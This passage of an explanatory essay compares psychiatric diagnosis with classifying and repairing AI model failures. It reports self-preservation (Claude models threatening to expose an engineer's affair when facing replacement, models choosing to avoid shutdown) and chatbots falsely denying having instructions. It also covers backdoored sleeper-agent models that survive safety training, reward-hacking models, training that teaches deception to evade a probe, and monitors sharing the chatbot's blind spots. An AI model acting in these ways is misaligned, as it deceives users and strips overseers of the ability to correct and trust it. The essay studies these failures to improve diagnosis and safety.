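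The team also reversed the usual arrangement by having a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, try to improve an early version of Opus 4.8. This time the agent could only write training data. In about 60 hours it closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released version, using roughly 2,400 examples from simple templates and public data sets. The agent worked toward that particular audit the whole time, which inflates its score, but the result is still strong for a method that doesn't involve looking for a cause.

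Chen and colleagues did consider mechanisms when choosing their tests. They point out that a model may lie because it is under pressure or because someone has told it to, and that a fix for one may not work for the other. They therefore chose unseen tests that involved the same mechanism as the tests the agents had worked on. They report success with "deception", but they treated only lying under pressure.

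### When the behavior stops and the cause remains

Doctors often control a disease without curing it. Insulin keeps people with type 1 diabetes alive, but it doesn't restore the cells they have lost. Antidepressants may work the same way for some people. In a British trial, Gemma Lewis and colleagues (2021) studied 478 patients who had taken antidepressants for a long time and felt well enough to stop. Within a year, 56% of those who switched to a placebo had relapsed, compared with 39% of those who continued. In both groups, some of the patients who relapsed presumably still had whatever had made them depressed, and the drug was not always enough to control it.

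A model can behave well and still have a dangerous fault. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this backdoor. When the researchers provoked the bad behavior and trained against it, the models learned to recognize the trigger more precisely, so they looked better in tests but were just as dangerous when the trigger appeared.

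Hubinger's team had planted that fault, but a similar one arose unplanned in models that learned to cheat during Anthropic's training. After safety training with ordinary chat questions, these models behaved well in chats but still misbehaved in longer tasks where they acted on their own. Testers who used only chat questions would have wrongly concluded that the safety training had fixed the problem.

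The automated researchers ran into a milder form of this when Chen and colleagues had them work on a single test for prompt injection. The winning method closed 71% of the gap on that test but only 2% on a second, and it did worse than the untreated model on a third. It had fixed the model's response to only one style of attack. On a larger model, the highest-scoring method also made the model refuse harmless requests. The researchers rejected that method, which resembles sedating an agitated patient.

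"Cured" can therefore mean at least four things, each harder to show than the one before:

- The behavior has stopped in the situations that people tested.
- It has also stopped in situations unlike those tests.
- It stays away after the model goes through further training.
- The process that produced it is gone.

Chen and colleagues have good evidence for the first and some for the second. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody tested the third. Testing it would require giving the repaired models extensive training on other tasks and then measuring the misbehavior again. Mechanism-based methods could provide the fourth, but their evidence can also mislead. A model whose sycophancy vector is suppressed to zero may still flatter people by a parallel route of the kind Lindsey's team found.

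How sure people need to be that a fault is cured depends on what would happen if it came back. If a chatbot flatters its users, it is probably enough that it behaves well in realistic tests after the repair and is checked regularly from then on. If a model writes code for a hospital, the company should at least try to bring the fault back, with new prompts and more training, before relying on the repair.

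### The comparison that would settle it

In psychiatry, the decisive experiment would randomly assign patients to treatment chosen from their symptoms or treatment chosen with the help of a biological measurement. David Oslin and colleagues (2022) ran such a trial, though they didn't measure the disorder itself. They tested 1,944 American veterans with depression for genes that affect how the body processes antidepressants, and gave the results right away to the doctors of half the patients. Those patients were slightly more likely to be in remission over the 24 weeks as a whole. At the end, 17.2% were in remission, compared with 16.0% of the others, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

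A similar trial for inflammation would have to choose its patients carefully. Suppose that 30% of depressed patients recover on standard treatment, and that 40% of those with raised CRP would recover on an anti-inflammatory drug. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between recovery rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, each group needs about

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

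patients, which comes to about 350. If only 27% of patients have raised CRP and the trial enrolls everyone, the average difference shrinks from 10 points to 2.7, and each group needs about 4,600. Researchers should therefore measure CRP first and randomize only the patients whose level is high. They would have to screen about 2,600 people to find the 700 they need.

The AI version would be cheaper. Organizers would choose a range of misbehaviors, some that arose in normal training and some that they had planted, and give copies of each faulty model to many teams. Every team could use the model's replies and training data, but only half could also read and alter its activations. All teams would have the same amount of computing power. Judges who did not know which team had repaired which model would score the repaired models in unfamiliar situations, before and after further training. They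 would also check which abilities the models had lost.

No one appears to have published this experiment. Anthropic's blind audit compared teams with and without access to the model's internals, but their task was to find a hidden goal, not remove it. The restricted sycophancy runs compared repairs, but only for one failure in one small model, with one run for each set of rules. Automated researchers now make the full experiment practical. Testing ten failures with two sets of tools, ten times each, would take 200 runs, and the repeats would show whether a gap like the 8-point one for sycophancy is real.

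## Where the comparison between patients and AI models fails

Those 200 runs would be practical because each could start from an identical copy of the same faulty model, whereas a psychiatrist can't copy a patient. Some differences between patients and AI models make AI failures easier to classify by mechanism than mental disorders, and others make them harder.

### Complete records and identical copies

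Jack Lindsey moved to AI from computational neuroscience, partly because brains are so hard to study. Lindsey says researchers can record only some of an animal's neurons for a limited time, and have to persuade the animal to do the task. Researchers studying a language model have neither problem, though complete recordings are still hard to interpret.

Engineers also benefit from a model having many identical copies. An engineer who finds out why one copy of Model A is wrong about grapefruit has learned about every copy and can send them all the same repair, whereas a doctor who finds out what keeps Anna awake has learned about one patient. The drawback is that a million conversations with Model A amount to a million observations of one patient, so they can support a claim about Model A but not about language models in general.

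Developers also know how they trained a model, whereas a psychiatrist relies largely on what a patient remembers of her childhood. Developers can even repeat the training with one thing changed. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four versions of a model from scratch to see how stories about AI affected its choices. Each version took about 20,000 hours on a high-end AI chip, even though the model was small by commercial standards. But outsiders seldom have a commercial model's training record.

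### Patients who are replaced every few months

Human biology changes slowly. Chlorpromazine, the first antipsychotic, came into use in the early 1950s and still works for patients born decades later because they have the same dopamine receptors. AI developers often replace a model within months, and may change its design, training text and post-training all at once. Anthropic has released several generations of models since Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku declined to answer the question about Michael Batkin, and the newest one may not decline in the same way. A behavioral label such as "invented a citation" still applies to any model that writes text.

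How much this matters depends on how often a mechanism found in one model also exists in another. Trott (2025) argues in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* that researchers have no clear principles for predicting this, or even for deciding when two models have the "same" mechanism. Two components might count as the same if they do the same job, appear at the same stage of training, sit in the same place, connect to the same neighbors, or have similar parameters.

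Trott tested two of these possibilities on *attention heads*, the components that move information between words. He looked for heads that attend mainly to the previous word, in nine training runs of each of four small models. These heads tended to appear at about the same point in training, after roughly two billion words or pieces of words, but their position in the network varied much more. An engineer therefore has to search for such a head again in each new model, whereas a neurologist knows where to find the amygdala in a new patient.

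Sparse autoencoders can also make two models look more different than they are. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on three models with different amounts of data, and compared each with one trained on 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words) for the same model. For Gemma-2-2B, one type of autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens preserved the model's predictions nearly as well as the 500-million-token version, but only 2% of its features strictly matched that version's features. With 50 million tokens, 29% matched. If two sets of features for the same model can differ this much, a mismatch between the sets for different models is weak evidence that the models differ.

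In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem by building one dictionary for four small models from different developers. They gave all four models the same text, and each model had its own encoder to translate its activations into the shared features and its own decoder to translate them back. The training also required the features chosen for one model to rebuild the activations of the others. The shared dictionary accounted for about 80% of the variation in the models' activations, compared with 83% for four separate dictionaries, and descriptions of its features carried over from one model to another.

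Some of that agreement exists because the training pushed the models to share features. Still, the team could connect new models to the dictionary without changing it or its descriptions. A mechanism-based manual would need something like this to outlast a single generation of models.

Models that share concepts may not share faults. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compared activation directions linked to emergent misalignment in four model families. Directions from Gemma and Qwen models reduced misbehavior in other families, while those from Llama did so only weakly. Gemma showed the least overt misbehavior, yet its direction transferred best, so the severity of the symptom was a poor guide to the direction's usefulness.

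The training method also affects whether fine-tuning makes a model broadly misaligned. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) compared two ways of fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B. LoRA trains a small set of added parameters, while full fine-tuning adjusts all of the model's parameters. LoRA produced broad misalignment and moved the model's activations toward the misaligned persona. Full fine-tuning moved them away from that persona and did not produce broad misalignment.

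These results are evidence against any list of mechanisms that omits which models it applies to. Such a list is still possible, but engineers would have to recheck its entries after each model release, while a doctor can use a textbook on dopamine for years.

### Whose standard a model fails

In 1992 Jerome Wakefield, a scholar of social work and philosophy, proposed that a mental disorder is a *harmful dysfunction*. A mental mechanism must fail to do what evolution shaped it to do, which Wakefield treats as a question of fact. The failure must also harm the person by the standards of her society, which is a value judgment. A woman who never learned to read is worse off, but she has no disorder if nothing in her mind has failed. A dysfunction that harms nobody isn't a disorder either.

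Critics object that psychologists often have to guess what evolution shaped a mechanism to do. The DSM-5 also relies on the idea of dysfunction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it excludes socially deviant behavior unless it reflects a dysfunction, so a clinician needs some view of what counts as one.

An AI model's function could be defined by what its training rewarded or by what its developer intended, so having a designer does not settle what that function is. Model B's training rewarded replies that people liked, and the model told the woman what she wanted to hear. If training plays the part of evolution, nothing in Model B has failed, but if the developer's intention sets the standard, it has a serious fault. *Psychopathia Machinalis* defines a pathology as a persistent departure from "normative or intended operation" but does not specify whose norms or intentions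 count.

There are at least three candidates: the developer's specification (its written account of how the model should behave), the user's wishes, and harm to the public. Suppose a pharmacy chain runs a chatbot whose system prompt tells it to recommend the chain's own vitamins first and to keep its instructions private. A customer asks whether the pharmacy told it what to recommend. The developer's specification lets businesses keep instructions private, provided that the model doesn't lie. Here are the verdicts on two ways of refusing to tell her:

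| Standard | "I can't discuss my instructions" | "I don't have any instructions" |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's specification | Correct | Failure, because it is false |
| User's wishes | Failure, because she wanted an answer | Apparent success, until she finds out |
| Public harm | Harmless if the vitamins are as good and as cheap as others; otherwise a failure | Failure, because customers can't rely on what the chatbot tells them |

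If the pharmacy collected ratings, the lie might well score higher than the honest refusal. Marks and colleagues discuss a similar pair of replies and predict that rewarding the false denial would teach the model to play a character who is more willing to lie in general. They base this prediction on their theory and don't report an experiment on this case.

A model's activations can't show which standard to judge its replies by. If a probe finds that a chatbot represents its instructions while denying that it has any, that is good evidence that the denial is a lie. But the probe can't show whether openly refusing to share those instructions would be a fault. This problem arises whether failures are classified by symptom or by mechanism, so an incident form needs another field for the standard that the reply failed.

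Psychiatrists have also changed what counts as a disorder when the people concerned had not changed. In 1973, after years of public protest and argument, the American Psychiatric Association's board voted to stop classifying homosexuality as a mental disorder. An AI company can revise its specification in an afternoon, perhaps without telling anyone, and a reply that used to count as a failure will then count as a success.

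### The character and the network

Whether the patient is the network or the Assistant depends partly on how much of a model's behavior the Assistant explains. Under the *persona selection model*, which Marks and colleagues defend, pre-training teaches a network to simulate a huge range of characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. If this theory were complete, engineers could explain misbehavior by the Assistant's traits, much as a psychologist might explain a person's misbehavior by that person's traits.

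Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the network has goals apart from those of the Assistant, the character it plays. The network might have its own goals and only act the part, or it might be a neutral simulator with no goals. Between these possibilities, a model trained to keep people talking might learn a simple mechanism that selects whichever character holds the user's attention, even though none of the characters has that aim. An engineer who studied only the Assistant's personality would never find that fault.

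One experiment by Marks and colleagues makes the boundary look blurred. They wrote a message in which a user offers Claude Sonnet 4.5 one of two tasks, depending on a coin toss. Heads meant a pleasant probability problem, and tails meant helping to poison a city's water. They stopped the message just before the result and let the model complete it. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Before post-training, the network was close to 50–50 across many versions of the experiment. The Assistant's preferences had apparently affected text that belonged to the user, though they don't think this settles the question.

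If the theory is mostly right, classifying AI failures by mechanism becomes easier. The network would represent the Assistant's dishonesty much as it represents that of a dishonest character in a novel, and researchers could build probes from the many novels available. But Marks and colleagues warn that their tools may be better at finding patterns left over from pre-training than patterns that post-training created, which would make the theory look more accurate than it is.

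### Labels that change what they describe

Unlike quarks, people may change when they learn how they have been classified. The Canadian philosopher Ian Hacking named this the *looping effect*. His best-known example is multiple personality disorder, which was a rare diagnosis until the 1970s, when books, television and specialist therapists taught the public what it looked like. Hacking reports that the first of these patients typically had two or three personalities, and that within a decade the average was 17. Psychiatrists then had to revise their description of a condition that their earlier descriptions had helped to shape.

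Something similar can happen to a language model without anyone telling it its diagnosis, because developers train new models on text that includes discussion of earlier ones. Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a sentence about not revealing "my secret goal of", and the model continued with "making paperclips". An AI that turns the world into paperclips is a stock example in writing about AI risk. Marks and colleagues think it extremely unlikely that anything in post-training rewarded that goal, so the model probably picked it up from such writing.

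Anthropic has given the same explanation for a more worrying failure. In tests set at a fictional company, Claude models that were about to be replaced sometimes threatened to expose an engineer's affair. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* quotes the company as believing the behavior originally came from internet text about evil AIs that want to preserve themselves. Anthropic's post-training at the time had made the behavior neither better nor worse. The quoted statement is a judgment about the cause and doesn't describe a comparison with a model that had never seen such text.

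Tice and colleagues made that comparison with their four small models. They gave each one thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions, one of them a misaligned choice such as avoiding shutdown. Some of the scenarios came from articles about AI risk and others from textbooks. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before post-training:

| Text about AI in the training data | Scenarios from articles | Scenarios from textbooks |
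|---|---|---|
| The usual amount | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The extra documents made up about 1% of the training text and described situations like those in the article scenarios. The good examples therefore worked partly because they resembled the test scenarios, but they worked just as well on the textbook scenarios, which they did not cover. The bad examples had a small effect on the article scenarios and none on the textbook scenarios. A model choosing at random would pick the misaligned action half the time, so 45% and 51% are both close to chance. The experiment is much better evidence that good examples help than that bad ones harm.

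After post-training, however, the model trained on extra documents about misconduct chose the misaligned action less often than the model trained on the usual text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a behavior may be easier to train away if the model has learned it well, though other ways of adding such documents did leave a lasting increase in misaligned choices. When all four models also had a standing instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on the usual text.

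Hacking's patients changed within their own lives, while the loop in AI models runs from one generation to the next. The AI loop is also easier to break, because a developer can filter a model's training text or add better examples, whereas a psychiatrist can't remove multiple personality from television. A widely read manual of AI disorders would also end up in the training text of later models, along with its case histories, and developers could handle it the same way.

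Using a label as a training target can also change what it detects. Suppose a company trains its model to get lower scores from a probe that flags deceptive replies. The score would fall whether the model learned to deceive less or to deceive in a way the probe doesn't detect. Questionnaires have the same problem when patients learn which answers get them discharged. Behavioral tests can have it too, but a misleading probe is worse because people rely on it to check the behavior. A sensible precaution is to keep some measurements out of training and use them only for checking.

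Marks and colleagues see a similar risk in training a model never to express emotion. The network might infer that the Assistant has no emotions, or that it has them and hides them. In the second case, the training would have removed a symptom and strengthened a habit of concealment.

### The case for and against clinical words

Hallucinating means perceiving something that isn't there, but a chatbot that invents a citation hasn't perceived anything. Some writers therefore prefer "confabulation", the neurologists' word for some patients with memory damage filling the gaps with false stories they believe. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology adopted the term in its 2024 guidance on generative AI.

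"Confabulation" is the better metaphor, but it implies a more specific cause, a gap in knowledge. That fits Model A, but not Model B, which had the right answer available, or a model that repeats a common mistake from its training text. Descriptions such as "invented a citation" or "agreed with a false claim" help an engineer more than either word, because they describe the behavior and leave the mechanism open. Clinical words can also hurt patients, for example when people with schizophrenia hear a joke about a "schizophrenic" chatbot.

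*Psychopathia Machinalis* presents its clinical vocabulary as a metaphor and argues that it makes strange behavior easier to describe, gives engineers and policymakers a shared language, and draws on centuries of experience with disordered behavior. The last point is the strongest. Someone who knows how two people can come to share a delusion might think to test what happens when a chatbot and a user reinforce each other's false beliefs, which the paper lists as a disorder. But researchers can take ideas for tests from psychiatry without giving AI failures Latin diagnostic names.

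Jeong rejects the charge of treating machines as people and says that Model Medicine rests on "structural isomorphism", meaning that doctors and AI engineers face the same kind of problem. Neither can directly see what is wrong inside a complicated system, so both must observe signs, run tests, compare the results with known conditions, treat, and follow up. This is a good reason to borrow medicine's procedures, but it doesn't require medicine's vocabulary, and it would apply equally to a mechanic with a faulty gearbox. Jeong's paper also goes further than this argument supports when it describes an AI agent as having "what appeared to be genuine cognitive experiences".

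Marks and colleagues offer a more useful defense, because it also shows where psychological words stop being appropriate. If a character in a story says that water boils at 50°C, the author may have meant the character to be wrong, or may not know the right temperature. They think a mistake such as "9.11 is larger than 9.9" is probably of the second kind, and comes from the network's own limitations, not from the Assistant's character. On this view, "flattering" is a fair description of Model B, since it predicts how the Assistant will behave with other users, but words such as "deluded" would be misleading for a model that miscounts the letters in "strawberry".

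### What engineers do instead

Engineers classified failures long before anyone compared chatbots with psychiatric patients. In the late 1940s the US military introduced *failure mode and effects analysis*, in which engineers list each part of a system, the ways it can fail, and the consequences. They distinguish the failure *mode*, which is what a part does wrong, from the failure *mechanism*, which is the process behind it. If corrosion makes a valve stick shut, the sticking is the mode and the corrosion is the mechanism. So engineers already record behavior and mechanism in separate fields, without treating the failed part as ill.

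*Fault tree analysis*, which Bell Laboratories developed in the early 1960s for a missile system, works backward from one bad outcome. Suppose a company adds an automatic checker to its medical chatbot. An unsafe answer reaches a user only if the chatbot gives one *and* the checker misses it. The chatbot gives one if it doesn't know the drug *or* if it yields to the user. If it fails to know the drug in 1% of conversations and yields in 2%, and the two are independent, the chance of an unsafe answer is

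1 − (0.99 × 0.98) ≈ 0.03

If the checker misses one unsafe answer in ten, about 3 in 1,000 conversations will end with a user reading one.

The calculation assumes that the checker's mistakes are unrelated to the chatbot's. If the checker is a copy of the same model, it may not know the drug either, and in the worst case it misses every unsafe answer and the rate is ten times higher. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure* and guard against it by using backup parts of a different design. The psychiatric schemes for AI have no term as precise. The danger is greater with AI models than with doctors, because a copy of a model provides little independent check on the original.

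*Psychopathia Machinalis* considered fault trees but chose psychiatry as its model because psychiatry deals with persistent patterns of behavior that emerge from a complicated adaptive system. The choice has some merit, since a fault tree needs a list of parts and the ways each can fail, and nobody has such a list for the inside of a neural network. Emergent misalignment would have been hard to predict with a fault tree, whereas a psychologist would more readily accept that a narrow lesson can change a whole character.

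Engineers also have methods for analyzing accidents in which no part breaks. Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed one that looks for missing or inadequate controls, including those that managers and regulators are supposed to provide. Her method would suit the GPT-4o update well, because an engineer using it would ask why the expert testers' doubts could not stop the release. A list of the model's symptoms or a diagram of its features would not lead an engineer to that question.
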